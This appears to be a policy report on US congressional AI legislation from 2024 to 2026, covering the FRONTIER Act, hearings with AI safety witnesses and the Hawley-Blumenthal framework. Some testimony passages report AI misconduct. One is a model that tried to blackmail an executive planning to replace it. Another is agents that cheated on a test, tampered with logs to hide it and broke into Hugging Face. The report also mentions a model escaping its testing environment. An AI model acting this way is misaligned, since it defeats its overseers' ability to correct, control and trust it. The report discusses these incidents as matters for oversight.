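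### What the task force concluded

The task force met more than 100 experts and published its report on 17 December 2024. The report ran to more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) quotes the members as calling it a blueprint for future action by Congress. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as driven by consensus, which limited it just as it had limited the Senate roadmap.

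The central idea was that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field, with the banking agencies covering banks and the drug regulator covering medicine. This works tolerably well for a biased loan decision or a faulty diagnostic tool. But no agency's field is general-purpose models, so no regulator is clearly responsible for the risks that safety advocates care about most.

The task force found limited evidence for restricting open models, which developers publish for anyone to download. It wanted Congress to concentrate on demonstrable harms and to evaluate how models affect the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set out the benefits and drawbacks of preemption and recommended a study of the rules already in force in each sector.

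The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that wanted Congress to license frontier models, complained that the report left out AI agents escaping human control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the report in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), saying the recommendations closely matched its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, described the recommendations as focused on the global race for leadership in AI. On loss of control, safety advocates had got less from the House than from the Senate, whose roadmap at least contained a paragraph on AGI.

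### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It covered many subjects, including worker training, cybersecurity and international standards. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors incorporated text from several older bipartisan bills, including one that would give a basis in law to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

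The first title was the part that mattered for catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main elements as transparency rules, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and checks by independent verification organisations. These organisations (IVOs) would be private bodies licensed by the government. In exchange, states would lose, for three years, much of their power to regulate AI developers.

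The sponsors had to defend the use of private verifiers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies they inspect. State attorneys general could opt in to receive confidential information and enforce the law alongside the federal Attorney General, so that one reluctant administration could not leave it unenforced. This was a real concession to the states, although they could enforce only federal rules.

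Critics objected to both the draft's safety rules and the loss of state power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The preemption clause was meant to attract Republicans and companies, but it was already losing the sponsors some conservative support.

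### Who the July bill covers

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two more members from each party. They kept most of the June draft's frontier rules and dropped the rest of the draft. The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties | When they begin |
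|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents | Public reports on enactment; incident reports once a channel opens, within 180 days |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | A public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Framework, audit and registration after one year |
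| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no required framework or audit, however capable its model was. This gap is odd because a company with no customers can still lose control of a model or have it stolen.

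The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Better methods generally let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so lowering the thresholds is the change most likely to matter for safety. A dangerous model trained with half the specified computing power would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

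### What a covered developer would have to do

A large developer would begin by publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
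- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The developer would set out in the framework which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. The developer would also have to follow its framework.

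The yearly auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. Because a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass this audit, very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their framework and other precautions were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass while still carrying a good deal of risk, which falls well short of the proof of safety that Bengio had wanted.

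The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer could not soften them first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its response to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that response was adequate. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the fixes, but the Under Secretary could do so by regulation. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

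People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without such protection, few organisations might be willing to do the work. But the protection also leaves the threat of losing its licence as the IVO's main reason to be careful. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had passed fell short of the standard and the IVO had not flagged the problem.

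Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to believe one had occurred. It would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents include any loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

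For most of these rules, the penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, and the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect it.

The bill's strongest sanction would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding and renewed it. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Tegmark's 2023 proposal would have placed the burden of proof on the developer, before release.

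This section would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. MLex reported that Trahan made this limit a selling point after the August recess, complaining that existing federal governance was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

The emergency power would be available as soon as the bill became law, but the IVO system would come much later. The licensing rules would be due after 180 days, and a very large developer would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the Under Secretary used all the time allowed, no company would need an IVO for about 18 months, and the first assessment could take another six months.

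### The bargain over state laws

Under the July bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They could still pass general laws, regulate the people who use or deploy AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at.

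The July clause was narrower in subject than the June draft, but it had no end date, while the draft had a three-year limit. States would have lost less of their power, but they would not have regained it until Congress acted.

The drafting also leaves two problems. First, the clause would take effect on enactment, but federal frameworks and audits would not be due for another year, so California might have been unable to enforce its own framework rule for a year with no federal rule in its place. Second, the word "new" is unclear. A state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new, even though the sponsors plainly meant to displace three such laws.

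Some critics of the June draft accepted the narrower preemption clause. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* quoted in its headline. *What They're Saying*, from the same office, collected further praise, including statements from the Institute for Law & AI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project, which took part in the Senate forums) and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Both had reservations about the bill. Endorsements selected by a sponsor are weak evidence of general opinion, but these show that some specialists in extreme risk thought the bill worth supporting with its preemption clause.

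Others thought the bill gave up too much. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the group's president, Brad Carson, said the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns. The group still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. However, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, points out that employees could use the confidential channel for incident reports, which is open to any member of the public. The sponsors had dropped the June draft's job protection for employees who make such reports. The channel is also weaker than it looks, because the Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

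*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong critique, notes that the Under Secretary, who must write these rules and license all the IVOs, exists only through one line in the definitions. The bill also provides no money for the office beyond fees to cover the cost of registering large developers. This is arguably a more serious fault than the missing whistleblower title, because an office without staff would miss every deadline in the bill.

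By early September, the only action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded after the bill's introduction was its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted 11 other AI bills or more general measures that may have got further in committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

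### The November revision and the SAFE AI Act

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act without a Republican partner. The July bill already had some version of the new bill's regulator (the Under Secretary), evaluations (the IVOs) and power to block dangerous models (the emergency orders). The clearest change is that stronger state laws would remain in force.

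That change meets the objection that Carson's group and many others had pressed since June. It also removes what AI companies stood to gain from the bill. The next House could pass it without Republican votes, but it would still need three-fifths of the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. The revised bill is therefore closer to what safety advocates want but probably harder to enact while Trump is in office.

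The draft SAFE AI Act from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy has the same main features and the advantage of a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its main weakness is the 18-month delay that Hashim and colleagues criticised. The July FRONTIER Act could have taken as long to start using IVOs, but it gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power in the meantime.

### Where the bill came from

Some of the sponsors have encouraged the idea that the bill grew out of earlier work by the task force's members. According to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who served on the task force, worked closely with Obernolte on recommendations that "informed the legislation". Of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, only Franklin and Obernolte served on the task force. Lieu, who co-chaired it, was not a sponsor. By this measure the SAFE AI Act has a stronger link to the task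 force, since Beyer and Jacobs both served on it.

The texts do not support a strong connection either. The task force wanted existing agencies to regulate AI sector by sector, whereas the bill would put one new official in charge of one class of developer, regardless of sector. The task force recommended studying preemption, but the bill would impose it. The bill also treats a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk, a subject the Center for AI Policy had found missing from the report. At most, the task force plausibly gave Obernolte standing on the issue and some practice working with Democrats.

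California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is a much closer match. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion and covers the same three kinds of incident, in nearly the same words, even specifying that theft includes "theft by false pretense". New York's RAISE Act has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois supplied a precedent for compulsory outside audits, the feature that, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft built on and greatly expanded.

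The IVOs have a different origin. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that its author and colleagues at Fathom, a non-profit, developed the model a decade ago. The claim is believable because several states had already considered bills based on the model. Fathom's main cause, however, is independent verification of AI rather than catastrophic risk. The bill's division of labour between Washington and the states resembles the one in a model statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Both leave control over the use of AI to the states, and both list consumer protection, civil rights, contract and criminal law among the powers that states keep.

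AI companies wanted something similar. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June that would write state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The printed June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is time-stamped 9:26 that morning, so the sponsors could hardly have drawn on the published blueprint, though OpenAI may well have put the idea to them earlier in private. The White House had issued an executive order against state AI laws in 2025, and this pressure for a single national rule probably explains the preemption clause better than anything the task force wrote.

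New model capabilities help explain the timing. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, justified her support for the bill by noting that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The incident may have made the provisions on loss of control easier for Republicans to defend, but it cannot be their source, because Trahan's office had already listed that risk among the verifiers' subjects in June.

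Safety advocates have a better claim to have influenced this bill than anything in the Senate roadmap, but their influence came through California legislation. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills there, and the sponsors of SB 53 included Encode and the Secure AI Project, both of which work on extreme risks from AI. SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had sponsored and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. After SB 53 became law, two members of Congress proposed much of it as national law, in a bill that would also have displaced the California law.

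A federal preemption bill would probably have appeared in 2026 without the advocates, because companies and the White House both wanted one. The advocates changed what its sponsors had to offer in return. Had no state passed a frontier law, there would have been less to preempt and less reason to accept audits and incident reports in exchange. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the June draft and then the bill, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the text between the two. Peters named no one, so his remark does little to show how much credit belongs to safety groups, consumer groups or others who sent in comments. But he was a sponsor who had seen both versions, and some of those groups had publicly requested one of the changes, a narrower preemption clause.

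## Safety-affiliated witnesses at congressional hearings, 2023–2026

Committee hearings are usually public, unlike the Senate's closed forums, so anyone can check what a witness asked for, which members repeated it and whether a bill followed. Several safety advocates testified between 2023 and 2026, and some members who heard them later sponsored bills that resemble their testimony. Most of those members were already interested in the subject, so the advocates' influence is hard to judge.

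### How a witness gets a seat

The chair of a committee or subcommittee chooses the subject and date of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses, while the minority party usually picks one. Republicans controlled the House in August 2026, so 19 House Democrats urged Speaker Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies and with independent experts (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

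Committee chairs depend on their staff to find witnesses. Noveck (2025) told a House panel that committee staffs were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget offices had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. An aide who needs an AI expert at short notice will probably start with people the office already knows, which favours groups with lobbyists in Washington.

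Private contact often comes before a public invitation. Between May and early August 2023, almost 50 people appeared at hearings and briefings on AI, while hundreds of other meetings took place in private, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023). In AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, Sarah West of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributed Sam Altman's friendly reception at a Senate hearing that May to events such as his private dinner with lawmakers. Safety advocates also use private meetings. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed bipartisan briefing for 16 September 2026 with Max Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

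The political scientists Ban, Park and You, in *Hearings on the Hill*, argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape what legislators learn from hearings. The three had earlier sorted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types of affiliation, such as labour unions and government agencies. Partisan incentives were the most important influence on whom members heard from, according to Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*

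That research is good evidence about who gets invited, but weaker evidence about whether testimony changes laws. If chairs invite witnesses who already agree with them, bills will tend to resemble the testimony even when it had no effect. Sorting witnesses by type of employer also doesn't distinguish a safety advocate at one think tank from an opponent at another.

A witness typically speaks for only about five minutes, so the benefits of testifying are modest. Testimony puts a claim on the official record with a name and date attached, and it can supply ideas or wording for a bill. It can also give a member who has no settled view on AI an issue to take up.

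### Counting the witnesses

No published count seems to sort witnesses at AI hearings by whether they are safety advocates. The closest is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which lists the affiliations of all 21 witnesses at the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach's text describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, which does not match the list. By the list's labels, 13 of the 21 witnesses had a present or past tie to the technology industry.

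The table adds two later hearings to her six and uses the same rule for safety advocates as the count for the Senate forums.

| Hearing | Date | Witnesses | Technology companies | Safety advocates | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary: rules for AI | 16 May 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Judiciary: principles for regulation | 25 July 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Judiciary: legislating on AI | 12 Sept 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
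| Judiciary: journalism | 10 Jan 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judiciary: election deepfakes | 16 Apr 2024 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Judiciary: insiders' perspectives | 17 Sept 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House China committee | 25 June 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Homeland Security: rogue AI | 30 Sept 2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **29** | **11** | **7** | **2** |

The seven are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, and the four advocates at the two later hearings. The doubtful cases are Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who criticises AI's unreliability more than its power, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whose work at Georgetown University covers AI and national security broadly. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic count as company witnesses, as Clark did at the forums. Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, who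 testified in 2026, run organisations that test frontier models. These organisations rely on developers for access but do not build such models, so the two men count as advocates.

The overall share of 24% is too high to represent AI hearings in general, because the two later hearings were included because they had safety witnesses. The Judiciary series, where three of 21 witnesses were safety-affiliated, is a better guide, though it covers only one subcommittee.

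Other chairs invited a different mix of witnesses. Industry witnesses dominated the panel at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing described in Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted formal safety standards, sent the committee written comments the day before the hearing.

### What senators took from the Judiciary hearings

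Leach looked for recurring ideas in the transcripts of the Judiciary series and found that senators often repeated the companies' claims without the qualifications. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach regards most of the promised benefits as hype. AI's progress has weakened that judgement, but her point about the borrowed language does not depend on it.

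The advocates had less success with their most ambitious proposal, the pause called for in the open letter of March 2023, which Bengio and Russell had both signed. At the July hearing, where both testified, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Russell had told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which did not help the case for a pause.

Blumenthal accepted that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and he and Josh Hawley published a framework for regulating AI that September. The hearings may have affected its contents, but the two senators had organised a series on AI oversight and were likely to propose something anyway.

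### The House China committee in June 2025

Safety advocates had a harder audience at "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, compared AI to the space race and called for tighter export controls. The witnesses were Clark; Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on advanced AI.

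Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, presented his case in terms the committee already liked. He told members that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The other was towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which he called a race of "humanity against time".

Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement, writing that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and suggesting that a treaty might be necessary. In his oral testimony he left out the line about survival and the word "treaty", and asked only for a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He also urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for the risks of losing control of them and of their use as weapons, a request that was not in his written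 statement.

The transcript, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records how members responded:

- *Raja Krishnamoorthi*, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and said he was writing an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. He did this in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken.
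- *Jill Tokuda*, a Hawaii Democrat, said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She then asked whether a loss of control in China or Russia could endanger everyone. Her time ran out, and she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.
- *Nathaniel Moran*, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development, and where the "red line" lay. Beall replied that the danger began when a system could build its own successors. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed.
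- *Dusty Johnson*, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He went on to ask about the location of data centres and whether too much safety might slow America down.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks on some high-risk AI should be compulsory. Clark said it was too early to require them and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Beall did not join the exchange, so the only answer came from a witness whose company would have been subject to the requirement.

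Opinions of the hearing varied. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but noted that Congress seemed ready to suspend state AI laws for a decade. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in the essay *Congress Asks Better Questions*, considered the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. The essay criticizes too much obsession with beating China. Both descriptions fit the transcript, since most of the questions were about chips, energy, jobs and competition.

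### The bill that followed, a year later

Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June 2026. It would have the Commerce Department decide which models pose significant risks and give their developers seven days to report certain events. The bill partly overlaps with the 2025 hearing.

| Said at the hearing in June 2025 | In Moran's bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beall: the danger starts when AI can build its successors | Developers must report evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the security or public safety implications could be serious |
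| Beall: a classified government programme to test for loss of control and weaponisation | No testing programme. Developers must report attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and capabilities that would help build weapons |
| Clark: companies should keep sharing incident reports voluntarily | Reports are compulsory, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation per day |
| Clark: in a contrived test, Anthropic's model tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it | Developers need not report behaviour that only a test drew out, unless it indicates what the model would do in use |

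The clause on automated research is the best evidence that the hearing mattered. Many groups want incident reports, but far fewer would think to include this capability, and Moran had discussed this same danger with Beall a year earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative explanation, cannot have prompted the clause, because the bill's text is dated 23 June and OpenAI did not disclose the break-in until July.

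Still, Moran raised the subject himself, in a question that already contained most of the answer. Someone had briefed him before the hearing, or he had read about it. If his source was the AI Policy Network, the credit belongs to the advocates rather than the hearing. Clark also warned Moran about AI systems designing their successors, so an AI company shares any credit the hearing deserves. The bill's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, quotes Beall praising Moran as leading "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party", but it doesn't mention where the idea came from.

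The closest match to the testing programme was a Senate bill. Three months after Beall testified, Hawley, with Blumenthal, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which provides for testing by the Energy Department. But the two senators had been working on oversight since 2023, and nothing ties their bill to a House hearing.

Moran's second bill was more a response to events. On 23 July 2026 he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Lieu's office, lists the Hugging Face break-in as one of two incidents the bill addresses. OpenAI had disclosed that break-in only days earlier, according to Politico's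 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Beall quickly endorsed this bill too, as did the Future of Life Institute and three other groups, but there is no sign that testimony produced it.

### "Rogue AI" in September 2026

Safety advocates had their strongest panel on 30 September 2026, when Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Three of the five witnesses were advocates: Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities; Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Hawley said he had also invited Altman, who declined.

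Painter gave senators an unusually detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of the cover-up.

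Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and steps to keep a model's written reasoning readable by people. When Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off systems were from communicating in ways people could not follow, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reasoning partly in something other than English.

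The most radical request came from Kokotajlo (2026), who in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* asked the government to push down the share of computing power that AI companies spend on AI research and development, perhaps to 10%. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around half. Such a cut would slow the companies down without stopping them from selling existing products. He put the chance of AI companies fully automating their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He also complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises.

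According to Liu, no senator took up the computing proposal. Hawley concentrated on making companies pay for damage their systems cause. This matched the testimony of Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He pointed out that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, which is difficult to establish when an AI agent did the damage. The fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, spoke mainly about protecting utilities.

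The senators also continued their familiar disagreement about China, which did not depend on the witnesses' testimony. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, both worried that a slowdown would let China get ahead. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### Did testimony change anyone's mind?

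The argument against the advocates having had much influence is that the members who invited them already agreed with them. Hawley had sponsored a frontier AI bill a year before he assembled the 2026 panel. Krishnamoorthi announced his bill before any witness testified, and Clark had already told him in a private meeting about an experiment with Claude, Anthropic's model. Members who cared more about China or jobs mostly asked about those topics, whatever the witnesses had said.

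This argument is strong against the idea that hearings convert opponents, but weaker against the idea that they help sympathetic members decide what to ask for. Moran seems to have arrived in 2025 already worried about automated research, but a worried member still has to choose among dozens of possible provisions. A witness who names one, and whose organisation is still in touch a year later, may well affect that choice. Tokuda's question is a similar, smaller example, because she attributed her description of superintelligence directly to Beall.

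Such help also has limited value. If Beall had not testified, Clark would still have warned about AI systems designing their successors, and the committee could easily have invited another critic of superintelligence. The advocates probably made a reporting clause on automated research somewhat more likely, and gave its sponsor an ally outside Congress. The gain is small, but testifying takes little effort, and few other House Republicans were writing bills on the subject.

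### The spread of the vocabulary

Nobody appears to have measured how often members of Congress say "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk", or how quickly the phrases have spread through bills. The closest attempt is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a web post that used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. About 20 members, including Hawley, Blumenthal, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda, seemed to take AGI seriously. Awareness of AGI did not follow party lines, but the members most concerned about human extinction were mostly Democrats.

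The author calls the scores noisy. The survey is a snapshot, so it cannot show a trend, and it records what members say, which may differ from how they vote. Tokuda's rating is based on very few statements, so the exchange with Beall may account for much of it.

Bill texts give a rough sense of the change. In 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill against "extreme risks" from AI, defined as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats (Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). These are mostly harms that people might cause using AI. In 2026 Moran's first bill covered models that resist shutdown, and the original FRONTIER Act listed loss of control as a reportable incident.

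*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that many American policymakers already recognised the possibility of losing control of advanced AI, well before those bills. By 2026, sponsors had become willing to write it into legal duties. Hearings may have made the phrase more respectable, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a closer source for it in California's SB 53.

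## The Hawley–Blumenthal framework and the bill that grew out of it

The clearest link between safety testimony and the text of a bill is the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led in 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified there on 25 July, and the two senators published a framework for AI legislation on 8 September. Two years later, the senators introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for deception and loss of control. Hawley had proposed licences for AI developers before either researcher testified, so the link is less direct than those dates suggest.

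### Licences for developers

Even earlier, at the subcommittee's hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman had suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. On 7 June Hawley published five principles for AI laws. Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023) lists them: a right to sue over harm, fines for collecting personal data without consent, limits on products for children, a ban on AI trade with China, and licences for anyone creating generative models. The list did not mention loss of control. The stated purpose of the licences, quoted by Fox News, was to "protect consumers and promote transparency".

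Hawley's interests had not changed much by July. Bengio and Russell came to warn about the most powerful systems, but Hawley asked the witnesses about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the September text. It called for:

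- an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition;
- liability for harm, with a right for victims to sue and no protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post;
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries;
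- disclosure of a model's training data, limits and accuracy, and a public database of serious incidents;
- notice and human review when AI makes important decisions about people, and strict limits on generative AI for children.

To keep a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The senators did not say which test results should stop a release. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported the licensing plan but asked for specific criteria in the eventual bill.

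### What the 2025 bill would do

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Detailed proposals came only in 2025, as separate bills. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin addressed liability in the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. The GUARD Act aimed to protect children and had the support of twelve senators by December 2025, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which replaced the licensing plan, had no sponsors besides Hawley and Blumenthal when they introduced it on 29 September 2025.

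The Senate bill as introduced covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days, and developers would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over a model's code, weights and training data, along with details of how they built it. Developers that had not complied could not release the model outside the company, even as a free download. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

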